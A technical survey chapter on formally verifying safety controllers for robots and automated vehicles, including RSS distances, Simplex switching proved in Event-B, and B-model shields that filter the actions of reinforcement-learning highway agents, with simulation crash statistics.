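In *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software*, Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran generated code on physical robots. They started from the final design of the exploration robot in the previous section, which had passed all four checks. RoboTool generated C++ directly from the RoboChart model, without the RoboSim comparison. In each cycle, the program reads the sensors, takes transitions until none is possible, and sets the motors. Programmers still had to write the code that operates each robot's hardware.

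The team ran the controller in a simulator and on two small wheeled robots, the e-puck and the Hexaberry. The e-puck's Linux board ran the simulation code unchanged. In one simulated run, the robot detected an obstacle at step 10 and began to turn, received a command at step 20 while still turning, and stopped at once. The simulations covered three of the four requirements but not the one about reading the odometer. Li and colleagues also plotted two runs of each physical robot, with similar results. They consider a few runs adequate because the software is deterministic. Determinism means that the same inputs produce the same outputs, but a few runs cover few of the possible inputs.

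On the physical robots, the infrared beacon disturbed the proximity sensors, so the robots swerved to avoid obstacles that were not there. The requirement to turn or reverse at an obstacle still held, since the model allows false alarms. The team reduced the problem by synchronising the beacon with the robots' control cycle. It also had to set a different turning time for the simulation and for each robot, whereas the earlier FDR checks had used 1.

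Nobody has proved the code generator correct. As a partial substitute, Li and colleagues recorded traces of the program's states and events, and used FDR to check whether the model allows them. The traces from the generated simulations passed. The generator handles only one controller with one state machine, so it could not yet produce code for the nuclear robot, which has three controllers.

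## A self-driving car that must hand over to a safe controller

The firefighting drone's safety function only needs to send the drone home when there is danger. Escaping danger is harder for a self-driving car on a motorway, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a collision. According to *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Hasuo, 2023), a car designed to let the driver look away from the road must be able to pull over before it hands back control. It has to cross a lane of traffic, reach the hard shoulder and stop at a chosen point.

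Kobayashi and colleagues modelled this manoeuvre in Event-B and discussed realistic problems with engineers at Mazda. In their model, an unverified program does most of the driving. The proof depends only on when that program must give up control, not on how it works.

### Two controllers and a switch

The first section mentioned the Simplex architecture as a way to keep a system safe without trusting its learned component. It has three parts:

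- The advanced controller drives with comfort and progress in mind as well as safety. It may contain a neural network.
- The baseline controller follows a few fixed rules and is simple enough for designers to prove it safe.
- The decision module checks the state of the car and the traffic in every control cycle, and chooses which controller drives.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor must intervene soon enough to help, but the learner hardly drives if the instructor always intervenes early. The paper therefore treats the switching logic as the main difficulty in the design. While the car is moving, the paper's decision module calculates every position the car could reach in the next moments and switches to the safe controller if any overlaps with an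 obstacle. Kobayashi and colleagues instead derive a formula in advance, so their module only has to evaluate it.

### A distance that allows for hard braking

The formula comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Nobody can model the software and sensors of every car, so RSS treats each car as a black box and sets rules for its outward behaviour. A rule consists of a condition and a proper response, which is the manoeuvre a car must carry out when the condition is about to fail. Each rule needs a proof that a car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition still holds. The rules fit the Simplex architecture well, because the decision module can monitor the condition and the baseline controller can carry out the response.

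The proofs assume that other drivers also follow certain principles, such as not cutting in recklessly. If a collision happens, somebody must have broken a rule, which is why the name RSS includes the word "responsibility". RSS does not protect a car from a driver who swerves into its side.

For a car travelling at speed v behind another at speed v_i, Kobayashi and colleagues use this minimum distance:

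```
d = max( 0,  v² / (2·b_min)  −  v_i² / (2·b_max) )
```

Here b_min is the deceleration of comfortable braking and b_max that of emergency braking. The first fraction is the distance the rear car needs to stop comfortably, and the second is the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as possible. With 20 m/s behind 15 m/s, b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

```
20² / (2·4)  −  15² / (2·8)   =   50 − 14.1   ≈   36 metres
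```

If worn tyres limit the rear car to 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop instead of 50, so a gap of 36 metres is about 17 metres too short.

This version also assumes that the rear car brakes at once. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) gives the original formula, which includes a response time in which the rear car may still accelerate. With a response time of one second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the rear car travels 21 metres, reaches 22 m/s and then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The required gap grows from 36 to 67 metres. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the response time out of the distance and account for it in the switching rule.

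### Reaching the hard shoulder

A car that only keeps its distance may never reach the shoulder, because traffic in the next lane can keep it where it is until it has passed the stopping point. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, therefore extended RSS to rules that also guarantee arrival. In their pull-over scenario, the car follows another vehicle in lane 1, two more vehicles travel in lane 2, and lane 3 is the shoulder. One way to reach the target has four steps:

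1. Adjust speed and position to fit between the two vehicles in lane 2.
2. Change to lane 2.
3. Change to the shoulder.
4. Stop at the target.

The conditions for these steps must be calculated backwards. Step 4 can succeed only if the car enters it with at least v²/(2·b_min) metres left, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s. Step 3 must therefore leave that much room and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in lane 2. This gives a stricter condition for starting step 3, which step 2 must establish. The car can merge behind both vehicles instead of between them, so the calculation produces a tree of possible plans. The overall condition is that at least one plan can still succeed.

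Hasuo compares three versions of the controller in two simulated scenarios. In the first, the advanced controller alone cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rule added, the car drove safely but failed to reach the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, it braked, merged behind the other vehicle and reached the shoulder. In the second scenario, all three versions reached the target, but only the goal-aware one saved time by accelerating and merging in front. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how often each version would succeed.

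The goal-aware method yields a baseline controller and the condition under which that controller works. Kobayashi and colleagues set out to prove in Event-B that the decision module switches to this controller in time, which the method does not establish.

### Three machines for the last step

They modelled each of the four steps separately but used the same sequence of refinements. For step 4, in which the car is already on the shoulder, the most abstract machine describes the car as a whole. Simplified, it reads:

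```
variables    x, v                                (position and speed)
invariants   0 ≤ x ≤ target
             0 ≤ v ≤ v_max
             target − x ≥ v² / (2·b_min)         (room to stop)

event run                                        (one control cycle)
    any x_new, v_new where
        x_new and v_new satisfy the invariants
        x ≤ x_new ≤ x + v + a_max/2
        v − b_max ≤ v_new ≤ v + a_max
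    then x := x_new, v := v_new
```

One cycle is one unit of time, so a car at speed v that accelerates at a_max throughout the cycle travels v + a_max/2. The last two guards describe what is physically possible. The first requires the result the designers want, much as the guard of AMAN_Update did for the landing schedule. The machine does not specify how a controller could achieve it.

The second machine introduces the Simplex architecture. A new variable, *ctrl*, records which controller is driving, and four events replace *run* so that either controller can keep control for the next cycle or pass it to the other. The events in which the advanced controller drives no longer have a guard requiring room to stop, because an unverified program can't be relied on to respect it. Guard strengthening still requires these events to leave enough room, so the decision module's rule has to ensure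 that they do.

The third machine describes the baseline controller's manoeuvre. The car cruises at its current speed and then brakes comfortably, for times that the controller calculates when it takes over:

```
cruising time  =  (target − x) / v  −  v / (2·b_min)
braking time   =  v / b_min
```

With 100 metres left at 20 m/s, the car cruises for 2.5 seconds and brakes for 5, covering 50 metres in each phase. The refinement specifies this exact motion in place of the guards that listed requirements, and its proof shows that the motion meets those requirements.

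### A rule derived from a proof obligation

The decision module must act before the car runs out of room. In the second machine, an invariant expresses this for one cycle ahead:

```
if ctrl = advanced, there is room to stop even after
one more cycle at full acceleration
```

An obvious rule would let the advanced controller continue if this condition holds now. With a_max = 2 m/s² and one-second cycles, a car at 20 m/s could travel 21 metres in the next cycle and reach 22 m/s, from which it needs 60.5 metres to stop. The rule would therefore require 81.5 metres in total.

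The proof that the event preserves the invariant fails. Suppose the car has 90 metres left, so the rule lets the advanced controller keep control for the next cycle too. The car accelerates, and after one second it has 69 metres left at 22 m/s. The decision module now orders a switch, but the switch takes effect only at the end of the cycle. By then the car has 46 metres left at 24 m/s and needs 72 metres to stop, so it overruns the target by 26 metres.

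The unproved obligation also shows how to repair the rule. After the event, the invariant must hold for the new position and speed:

```
target − (x_new + v_new + a_max/2)   ≥   (v_new + a_max)² / (2·b_min)
```

The guards on physics limit x_new to x + v + a_max/2 and v_new to v + a_max. Putting in these largest values gives a condition that the decision module can check before the car moves:

```
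target − x   ≥   2v + 2·a_max  +  (v + 2·a_max)² / (2·b_min)
```

Kobayashi and colleagues report that they found their switching condition by trying to discharge the obligation. The condition covers the next two cycles instead of one. At 20 m/s, the car can travel 44 metres in two cycles and reach 24 m/s, and it then needs another 72 metres to stop. The advanced controller may therefore keep control for another cycle only if at least 116 metres remain.

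The worst case shows that this is exactly enough:

| Time | Speed | Distance left | Needed to keep the advanced controller | Decision for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 116 m | 116 m | advanced |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 95 m | 132.5 m | baseline |
| 2 s | 24 m/s | 72 m | – | baseline starts braking |
| 8 s | 0 m/s | 0 m | – | – |

The slow control cycle accounts for much of this distance. With cycles of a tenth of a second, the same calculation for 20 m/s gives 56 metres, only 6 more than the car needs to stop from that speed.

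### Limits on an arbitrary driver

The remaining guards let the advanced controller do anything except reverse, exceed v_max or accelerate by more than a_max. An unverified program may break these limits, so something else has to enforce them, such as a limiter between the program and the motor. If the car can in fact accelerate at 3 m/s², perhaps because it is going downhill, it travels 46 metres in two cycles and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 84.5 metres to stop but has only 70 of its 116 metres left.

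The guards also allow the advanced controller to stop the car 50 metres before the target and leave it there. The car has enough room to stop, so the decision module does not intervene. A takeover would not help, because the baseline controller starts by cruising at the current speed, which is zero. The invariants therefore prevent an overrun but do not guarantee arrival. This may not matter much if the car is already on the shoulder, but the "goal-aware" part of the method applies only once the baseline controller takes over from a moving car.

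In step 3, the model assumes that the change to the shoulder takes a fixed time. A variable counts the cycles, and when the time is up, the model treats the car as being on the shoulder. It does not represent the car's sideways position. If the real lane change takes a second longer than planned, the car may still be partly in lane 2 when the model moves on to step 4, which ignores the vehicles in that lane. The model also cannot represent an advanced controller that gives up a lane change halfway.

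The published version of step 3 also seems to contain a misprint. It moves the vehicle ahead by half its speed in each cycle, so a vehicle at 15 m/s advances only 7.5 metres per second. With that formula, a car following at the same speed would keep losing distance, and the proof could not work. Rodin checks the formulas in its own files, but a reader reusing the model from the article has to catch such an error without it.

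### When another car brakes

The most questionable assumption is that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. The proof relies on the car never getting closer to the vehicle ahead during the lane change, which holds because the car starts no faster than that vehicle and its baseline controller does not accelerate.

Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, slightly more than the 14 metres the RSS formula requires. The vehicle ahead brakes hard and stops after 14 metres. If the car brakes at once, it needs 28 metres and stops about a metre behind the other vehicle. But if three seconds of the lane change remain and the target is still far away, the verified baseline controller keeps the car cruising for all three seconds, and the car hits the stationary vehicle after two. The plan that guarantees arrival is more dangerous here than the original rule, which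 would have made the car brake.

Eberhart and colleagues combine both rules to solve this problem. Their car has two baseline controllers. The goal-aware one takes over from the advanced controller, and if another vehicle changes speed, it hands over to one that only avoids collisions. They proved two guarantees for this arrangement:

- If the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the car stops at the target and keeps a safe distance throughout.
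- If they change speed, the car still avoids collisions but may miss the target.

The second guarantee assumes that nobody runs into the car from behind and that the other vehicles stay between the legal minimum and maximum speeds. As stated, it therefore does not cover a vehicle that brakes to a standstill on a road with a minimum speed, although the RSS distance allows for such braking.

Control can also pass back once the danger is over. This creates a liveness problem, because two controllers that keep handing over to each other might never complete the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues prove that limiting the number of switches prevents this, and also offer a solution that uses timers.

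They tested the arrangement in simulation with a research prototype from Mazda as the advanced controller. The prototype generates many short paths and chooses the one with the best score; it is not a neural network. There were no collisions, and the car reached the target in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, the car was accelerating to merge in front of a vehicle in lane 2 when the next vehicle in that lane braked for half a second. The collision-avoiding controller slowed the car, and the goal-aware one then completed the original plan. When the braking lasted two seconds, the gap became too small, so the car merged behind the first vehicle.

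### Errors in perception

All these proofs assume that the decision module has the exact positions and speeds. Kobayashi and colleagues say that designers can add safety margins, like the one for the train's sensor in the first section. The proof would determine the margin from an assumed limit on how far the target's perceived position can be from its true position.

For example, suppose the perceived target is within 5 metres of the true one and the measured speed is within 1 m/s of the true speed. A car with a measured speed of 20 m/s may be travelling at 21 m/s, so in two cycles it can cover 46 metres and reach 25 m/s. It then needs 78 metres to stop. With another 5 metres for the position error, the advanced controller needs about 129 metres, instead of 116, to stay in charge.

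The baseline controller also needs a margin. If it aims for a perceived target that is 5 metres too far ahead, the car overruns the true target by 5 metres. The controller has to aim 5 metres short of the perceived target, so the car stops between 0 and 10 metres before the true one, even if its speed is measured perfectly. The designers must therefore replace the goal of stopping exactly at the target with stopping at most 10 metres before it.

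Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021) had already automated such calculations in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*. Their plug-in for Rodin takes a model with perfect sensors and a limit on the sensor error, and changes the controller so that it stays safe. Their example is a heater that must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C. If the water is at 32 °C but the sensor reads 29, the original controller may heat it by 11 degrees, to 43 °C. If the error is at most 3 degrees, a reading of 29 means the water is between 26 and 32 °C. The revised controller heats it by 4 to 8 degrees, which is safe for every temperature in that range.

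The method also shows how accurate a sensor must be. In a second version of the heater, the controller saves energy by changing the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already in the permitted range. The revised controller can tolerate a sensor error of up to 2 degrees if it must obey this limit whenever the water might be in range, and up to 5 degrees if it may ignore the limit when the reading leaves this uncertain. Above 5 degrees of error, the possible temperatures span more than 10 degrees, so no single change can bring all of them into the permitted range.

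This method works for a camera system that misjudges the distance to a vehicle by up to 5 metres, but not for one that sometimes fails to detect the vehicle at all. The decision module would then treat the lane as empty, and increasing the safety distance would not make it switch to the safe controller.

### Motion between the cycles

The Event-B model updates position and speed once per cycle, so its invariants apply only at those moments. That is enough to rule out an overrun, because a car that cannot reverse and has not passed the target by the end of a cycle cannot have passed it during the cycle. An unsafe gap to another vehicle could still go undetected, because the gap can shrink and recover within one cycle.

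Even for this limited treatment of motion, Kobayashi and colleagues needed an extension of Event-B to use real numbers. Rodin's automatic provers are weak on real numbers, and the team had to prove every obligation by hand. Rodin had automatically proved about 80% of the obligations for the arrival manager, which counts in whole minutes and pixels.

*Autonomous System Safety Properties with Multi-Machine Hybrid Event-B* (Banach, 2024) uses Hybrid Event-B to describe the motion itself. Every variable is a function of time, and there are two kinds of event. A mode event changes variables instantly, like an event in ordinary Event-B. A pliant event changes them continuously over a period of time, often according to a differential equation. The two kinds alternate, with each pliant event running until a mode event becomes possible and interrupts it.

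In this notation, the car's braking would be a pliant event in which x changes at the rate v, and v at the rate −b_min. The invariant about room to stop must now hold at every instant. To prove this, one can calculate how fast the spare room changes:

```
rate of change of   target − x − v²/(2·b_min)
                =   −v  +  (2·v·b_min) / (2·b_min)
                =   0
```

The spare room stays constant while the car brakes, so if the invariant holds when braking begins, it holds until the car stops. While the car cruises, the second term is missing and the spare room shrinks at rate v. A mode event must therefore start braking before the spare room runs out.

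Refinement in Hybrid Event-B preserves real time. For example, a detailed model can split a 7.5-second abstract pliant event into 2.5 seconds of cruising and 5 seconds of braking, with a new mode event in between. The mode event refines *skip*, as new events do in ordinary Event-B. Cruising and braking take time, so they cannot refine *skip* and must both refine the abstract pliant event.

Banach uses Hybrid Event-B to model a controller, two drones and three responders at the scene of an accident or disaster. One invariant requires all of them to have the same list of hazards, except during short periods reserved for updates. Hybrid Event-B had no tool support at the time, so Banach kept the model simple enough to check most obligations by inspection.

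The drones move oddly in this model, and those obligations do not reveal it. The published equation multiplies a constant, described as the drone's velocity, by the whole distance to the next waypoint, so every leg of the route takes the same time, however long it is. If the constant is 0.1 per second, a drone takes ten seconds to fly 10 metres and also ten seconds to fly a kilometre, which means flying at 100 m/s. No invariant limits the drone's speed, so even a perfect proof tool would accept this model.

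Dupont, Aït-Ameur and colleagues brought continuous motion into Rodin in *Event-B Hybridation* (2021). They wrote theories for the necessary mathematics, including differential equations. They also wrote a generic model of a controller and its physical surroundings, which designers refine into their own system, and applied it to two case studies from the literature. Rodin can then generate the obligations and check the proofs, which Banach had to do without a tool. Finding the proofs can still take much manual work, as it did for the pull-over model. Kobayashi and colleagues expect links between Rodin and external solvers to reduce this work. They also suggest using techniques like those of Dupont's group to refine their own model further, until it describes the software of an actual controller.

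## Highway driving by reinforcement learning under a safety shield

The advanced controller in the Mazda tests was a conventional planning program. Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel instead used a neural network to drive the car and a B model to block its dangerous decisions. Unlike the Simplex architecture, this kind of safety shield leaves the learned component in control at all times and restricts the actions it can choose.

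The network learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Vu's agents use the Deep Q-Network algorithm, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Later rewards count for less in this total. With Vu's discount factor of 0.9 and one decision per second, a collision ten seconds away has about 39% (0.9⁹) of the weight of a collision in the next second.

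The simulator, highway-env, puts the agent's car on a three-lane motorway with other traffic. Once per second, the agent receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles and chooses one of five actions: LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER or IDLE, which keeps the current lane and speed. By default, the agent earns a speed reward that rises from 0 per second at 20 m/s to 0.5 at 30 m/s, earns up to 0.1 per second for using the right-hand lane, and loses 1 for a collision. Driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 for two seconds offsets the penalty for a collision, but a collision also ends the run, so the agent earns no further rewards.

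The first agent, Base, learned to take risks and crashed in more than half of its runs. For a second agent, Higher Penalty, the team doubled the penalty for collisions and the reward for driving in the right-hand lane. Training took about 15 minutes per agent.

### Guards as a filter

The B model contains one operation for each action, and the operation's guard states when the action counts as safe. In every cycle, the shield works as follows:

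1. ProB receives the observed positions and speeds and copies them into the model's variables.
2. It checks that the last action had the expected effect, for example that the car did not slow down after FASTER.
3. It evaluates the five guards and sends the agent a list of the enabled actions.
4. The agent takes the enabled action with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose the network estimates 8.1 for FASTER, 7.9 for IDLE and 7.0 for SLOWER, and the next car is 35 metres ahead. Without the shield, the agent would accelerate. The guards disable FASTER at this distance, so the agent takes IDLE. ProB can do this without information about how the network computed its estimates.

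| Action | Disabled if |
|---|---|
| FASTER | the car ahead is less than 40 m away |
| IDLE | the car ahead is less than 30 m away |
| LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT | a car on that side is within 10 m in either direction, 10–30 m ahead and slower, or 10–20 m behind and faster |
| SLOWER | the car ahead is less than 10 m away and a lane change is enabled |

The agent always has at least one action, because SLOWER is disabled only when a lane change is enabled. However, as Vu describes the guards, none of them requires a lane to exist on the side the car would move to. LANE_LEFT is therefore always enabled for a car in the left-hand lane, because there is no traffic further left. If that car comes within 10 metres of the one ahead, SLOWER is disabled and the car behind cannot brake.

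### A thousand runs per agent

SimB ran each agent 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it. Each run lasted 60 seconds unless the car crashed. SimB then used statistical validation to estimate how often the agents met various requirements.

| | Base | Base with shield | Higher Penalty | Higher Penalty with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 45.4% | 91.8% | 78.5% | 97.4% |
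| Runs with safe distances throughout | 6.4% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 70.5% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 23.4 | 21.5 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| Average distance (m) | 876 | 1,213 | 1,117 | 1,238 |

The shielded cars drove more slowly but earned more reward and travelled further, because fewer crashes cut their runs short. Higher Penalty with the shield had the best result in the table, but it still crashed 26 times in 1,238 kilometres, or about once every 48 kilometres, which is poor by the standards of real traffic.

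Almost all of these collisions happened in the same way. The agent's lowest target speed was 20 m/s, so once it had slowed to that speed, SLOWER had no further effect, although the guard classed it as safe. If the car ahead was driving at 18 m/s, a 30-metre gap closed in 15 seconds while the agent kept choosing SLOWER. Lowering the minimum to 19 m/s did not solve the problem, because the agent then sometimes fell behind all the other cars and drove alone, which avoids collisions without showing that it can handle traffic.

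In the one run of the thousand that ended differently, the agent's car and another car were in opposite outer lanes and both moved into the centre lane at the same moment. The guards use the positions and speeds at the start of the cycle, so they do not account for another driver's decision to change lane.

To investigate a crash, the team replayed its recorded trace in ProB. In one run without the shield, Base moved to the centre lane at high speed and hit the car ahead. With the shield on, ProB could not replay the trace because the guard of LANE_LEFT was false when Base changed lanes, so the shield would have blocked that move. The agent would then have taken another action and the run would have continued differently, so the team ran the simulations again after each change to the guards.

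### Distances that depend on speed

A fixed limit of 40 metres is too short at high speed. Leuschel wrote a second shield whose guards use the safety distance from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), including the response time. The following gaps result if both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the agent's car can accelerate at 5 m/s², and it reacts after one second:

| Speed of agent's car / car ahead | Gap for SLOWER | Gap for IDLE | Gap for FASTER |
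|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 m/s | 0 m | 20 m | 45 m |
| 25 / 20 m/s | 22.5 m | 47.5 m | 77.5 m |
| 30 / 20 m/s | 50 m | 80 m | 115 m |
| First shield, any speed | – | 30 m | 40 m |

When the agent and the car ahead both drive at 20 m/s, the first shield is stricter than necessary for IDLE. When the agent drives at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, the shield allows the agent to accelerate with little more than a third of the gap it needs.

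The team also retrained both agents with target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, so that SLOWER could bring the car to a stop, and increased the reward for speed. To test the shields harder, it trained a third agent, Adversarial, with rewards for speed, lane changes and collisions. In Vu's results, the agents crashed this many times in each set of 1,000 runs:

| Crashes in 1,000 runs | Base | Higher Penalty | Adversarial |
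|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 70 | 20 | 995 |
| With the first shield | 1 | 1 | 761 |
| With the RSS shield | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The new training alone raised Base's share of collision-free runs from 45.4% to 93.0%, slightly above the first shield's 91.8%. Vu points out that the two shields are almost indistinguishable with such careful drivers. The RSS shield's large advantage is visible only with Adversarial.

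Adversarial still crashed 13 times under the RSS shield, mostly at top speed, when its braking distance exceeded the distance at which it could detect other cars. The simulator reports vehicles up to 200 metres ahead. A car at 40 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs all 200 metres to stop, and a one-second response adds another 40. A shield for this car would also have to limit its speed when the road ahead appears empty.

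A thousand runs without a crash exclude collision rates much above 0.3% per run with reasonable confidence, but collisions are still possible. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 runs without a collision would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In these runs, a rate of 0.3% is about one collision every 400 kilometres. The result applies only to these agents in this simulated traffic.

### What a proof would require

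*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, presents shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. That description does not fit Vu's shields, whose guards people wrote by hand and tested statistically. A proof would need an invariant I, describing the situations from which the car can still avoid a collision. Writing s for the current situation, G for the guards and s′ for the situation one second later, the obligations are:

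```
I(s)                             ⊢   no collision in s
I(s)                             ⊢   at least one guard G_a(s) is true
I(s),  G_a(s),  Next_a(s, s′)    ⊢   I(s′)             (for each action a)
```

Next_a must include everything the other drivers might do during that second, and the proof must also exclude collisions between s and s′. Together, the second and third lines mean that a safe action always exists. The first shield satisfies the second line on its own, but an enabled action need not be safe. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary vehicle 10 metres ahead may have SLOWER enabled and will still crash. The invariant must exclude this situation, and the guards must keep the car from getting into it. Vu acknowledges that if other cars surround the agent's car, there may be no action that guarantees the safety distance.

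The published B model cannot support such a proof. Its FASTER operation allows the other vehicles to be anywhere afterwards and sets the variable *Crash* to either true or false. This works for a filter, because ProB overwrites the variables with new observations every second, but an invariant requiring *Crash* to be false fails immediately. To prove that invariant, someone would have to specify in the model how far each vehicle can move in a second, and then show that the simulator stays within these limits. A safety property proved for that model would also hold for the shielded agent, since the agent could do only what the model allows.

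Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check before deployment whether a safe action always exists. If not, the designers have to reconsider their requirements or the system. Kim, Corsi and colleagues contrast this check with methods whose guarantees are only empirical and hold only on average.

A program can also compute the shield from a model of the traffic. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for highway-env with a required distance of 20 metres, no permitted risk and no time limit. The computation took from 0.1 seconds for two lanes at a fixed speed to 50 seconds for three lanes at variable speeds. The largest shield had a size of 232,216, but it could be represented by a decision tree of size 555, which is easier for people to inspect. The shield's guarantee still depends on the traffic model and on whether 20 metres is enough at the speeds driven.

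### Correcting the agent's choice

Vu's results helped inspire the modelling challenge for the ABZ 2025 conference. The challenge came with a written specification, the simulator and trained agents, both ordinary and adversarial, for roads with one or several lanes. The main requirement was to avoid collisions. The conference proceedings contain five responses to the challenge.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues let the agent choose an action first and then replace it if necessary. Their rules form a model that runs alongside the simulator and is written in Asmeta, a toolset for abstract state machines. If the gap is at most the RSS distance, the model changes the action to SLOWER. If the gap is much larger, one version of the model changes the action to FASTER. On a three-lane road, another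 rule moves the car to the right-hand lane when that lane is free.

Before the simulations, the team used a model checker to verify properties of the rules, for example that a gap below the RSS distance always leads to SLOWER. This property nearly restates the rule, so verifying it confirms that the model implements the rule, but not that the rule prevents collisions.

The tests covered 24 combinations of agent, road, rules and reaction time, with 50 runs of up to 100 seconds each. The agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the rules and in one of 800 runs with them. Adversarial agents caused 200 of the 210 crashes. Starting, running and stopping the rules took an average of at most about six seconds per run, or 30 milliseconds per decision.

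The single crash under the rules occurred because the simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead to the agent. If all four are in other lanes, the list omits the next car in the agent's own lane, and the rules do not intervene because they have no car ahead to measure against. In this case, the car appeared on the list only as the agent overtook another vehicle, too late for a controller that acts once per second. With two decisions per second, Bombarda and colleagues saw no crashes, including in 50 additional runs.

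The same limit affects the rule for moving right, which treats a lane as free if no vehicle would be observed ahead after the change. A faster car approaching from behind therefore does not prevent the manoeuvre. Vu's guards for lane changes do check for such cars.

The strictest rules also brought back the problem of the train that stays at position 5. These rules make the car brake whenever the gap is shorter than the worst-case safety distance. Once the car ahead was out of range, the rules no longer applied, and the ordinary one-lane agent slowed to a halt on its own. It travelled 80 metres in 100 seconds without a collision. The same agent had covered 970 metres without any rules, also without a collision, and it covered 1,440 metres with the rule for accelerating.

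### Looking one cycle ahead

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) calculate the consequences of each action before the car takes it. The agent ranks its actions, and a model checker searches for a way the first one could break the safety rule before the next cycle. If the checker finds a violation, it tries the second action, and so on. Because the search starts from the observed situation and covers only one cycle, it avoids most of the state explosion that stopped ProB on the larger versions of the arrival manager.

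The safety rule requires a time to collision of at least two seconds with every other vehicle, a threshold that follows Japanese and United Nations guidelines. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The team reports that the shield prevented collisions effectively on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of driving efficiency, but its project summary doesn't include crash counts.

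A search of one cycle can allow an action that leaves no safe action in the next. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s in a single lane, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a stationary vehicle 95 metres ahead:

| Time | Action | Gap | Speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | IDLE | 95 m | 30 m/s | 3.2 s |
| 1 s | SLOWER | 65 m | 30 m/s | 2.2 s |
| 2 s | – | 37.5 m | 25 m/s | 1.5 s |

IDLE passes the check, because the time to collision stays above two seconds for the whole cycle. One second later every action breaks the rule, and the car needs 90 metres to stop but has only 65. The RSS formula would have disabled IDLE at the start, when the car could still have stopped in time. The pull-over model in the previous section avoided this problem with a condition that covered the next two cycles and all the braking after them.

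In another answer, *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) wrote their own driving agent in the language Stark and used statistical model checking to measure how well it stays safe under disturbances. Another team modelled the RSS rules in a process algebra.

### A proof for one lane

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a controlled car never collides, however long the journey lasts. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with continuous motion, like those modelled in Hybrid Event-B. The paper models two cars on a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits. The controlled car makes a decision at least every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals, and its brakes always provide a deceleration between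 b_min and b_max.

If the controlled car is behind, the proof compares the points at which the two cars would stop. With x and v for its position and speed, and x_o and v_o for those of the other car, the invariant for a braking car is

```
x + v²/(2·b_min) + car length   <   x_o + v_o²/(2·b_max)
```

As long as the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, the left-hand side cannot increase. The right-hand side cannot decrease, because the other car never brakes harder than b_max. The condition therefore remains true. It also excludes a collision. At the moment of contact, x plus the car length would equal x_o, which leaves

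```
v²/(2·b_min)   <   v_o²/(2·b_max)
```

Since b_min is at most b_max, the rear car would have to be slower than the front car. But then the gap would be growing, so the cars could not have just come into contact.

The controller may choose another acceleration only if it can still brake safely at its next decision, up to T seconds later. Otherwise, a fallback applies the brakes. Braking is therefore always a safe option, provided that it is sufficient at the start of the journey and the measurements are exact. Vu did not prove this property for either of the B shields.

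The team separately proved the case of a car approaching from behind, with acceleration as the fallback. The model contains only one other car, so it does not cover a car that has to brake for a vehicle ahead while another follows too closely. The proof does not cover lane changes either. According to CORDIS's *Correct-by-construction solution for autonomous driving*, the European project CertiLane aims to develop a lane-change controller with machine-checkable evidence.

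Prebet and colleagues used refinement to apply the result to a neural network with three outputs, the largest of which determines whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. They proved that a controller with such outputs and the same safety check refines the general one, so the guarantee carries over. They then used the verified model to derive a formula that determines which of the three actions are safe for given positions and speeds. The formula can serve as a monitor, which replaces an unsafe action with braking, or as a shield, which selects the safe action the network ranks highest. It can also serve as a specification for the network itself.

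### Unsafe decisions in a network without crashes

Their first network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues tested it in 1,000 runs in the simulator's usual traffic and in another 1,000 in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car had weaker brakes:

| Runs with a crash | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
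| Emergency braking | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In usual traffic, the network appeared flawless. Its average reward was 17.63 with or without the shield, but fell to 16.72 with the monitor, which braked unnecessarily.

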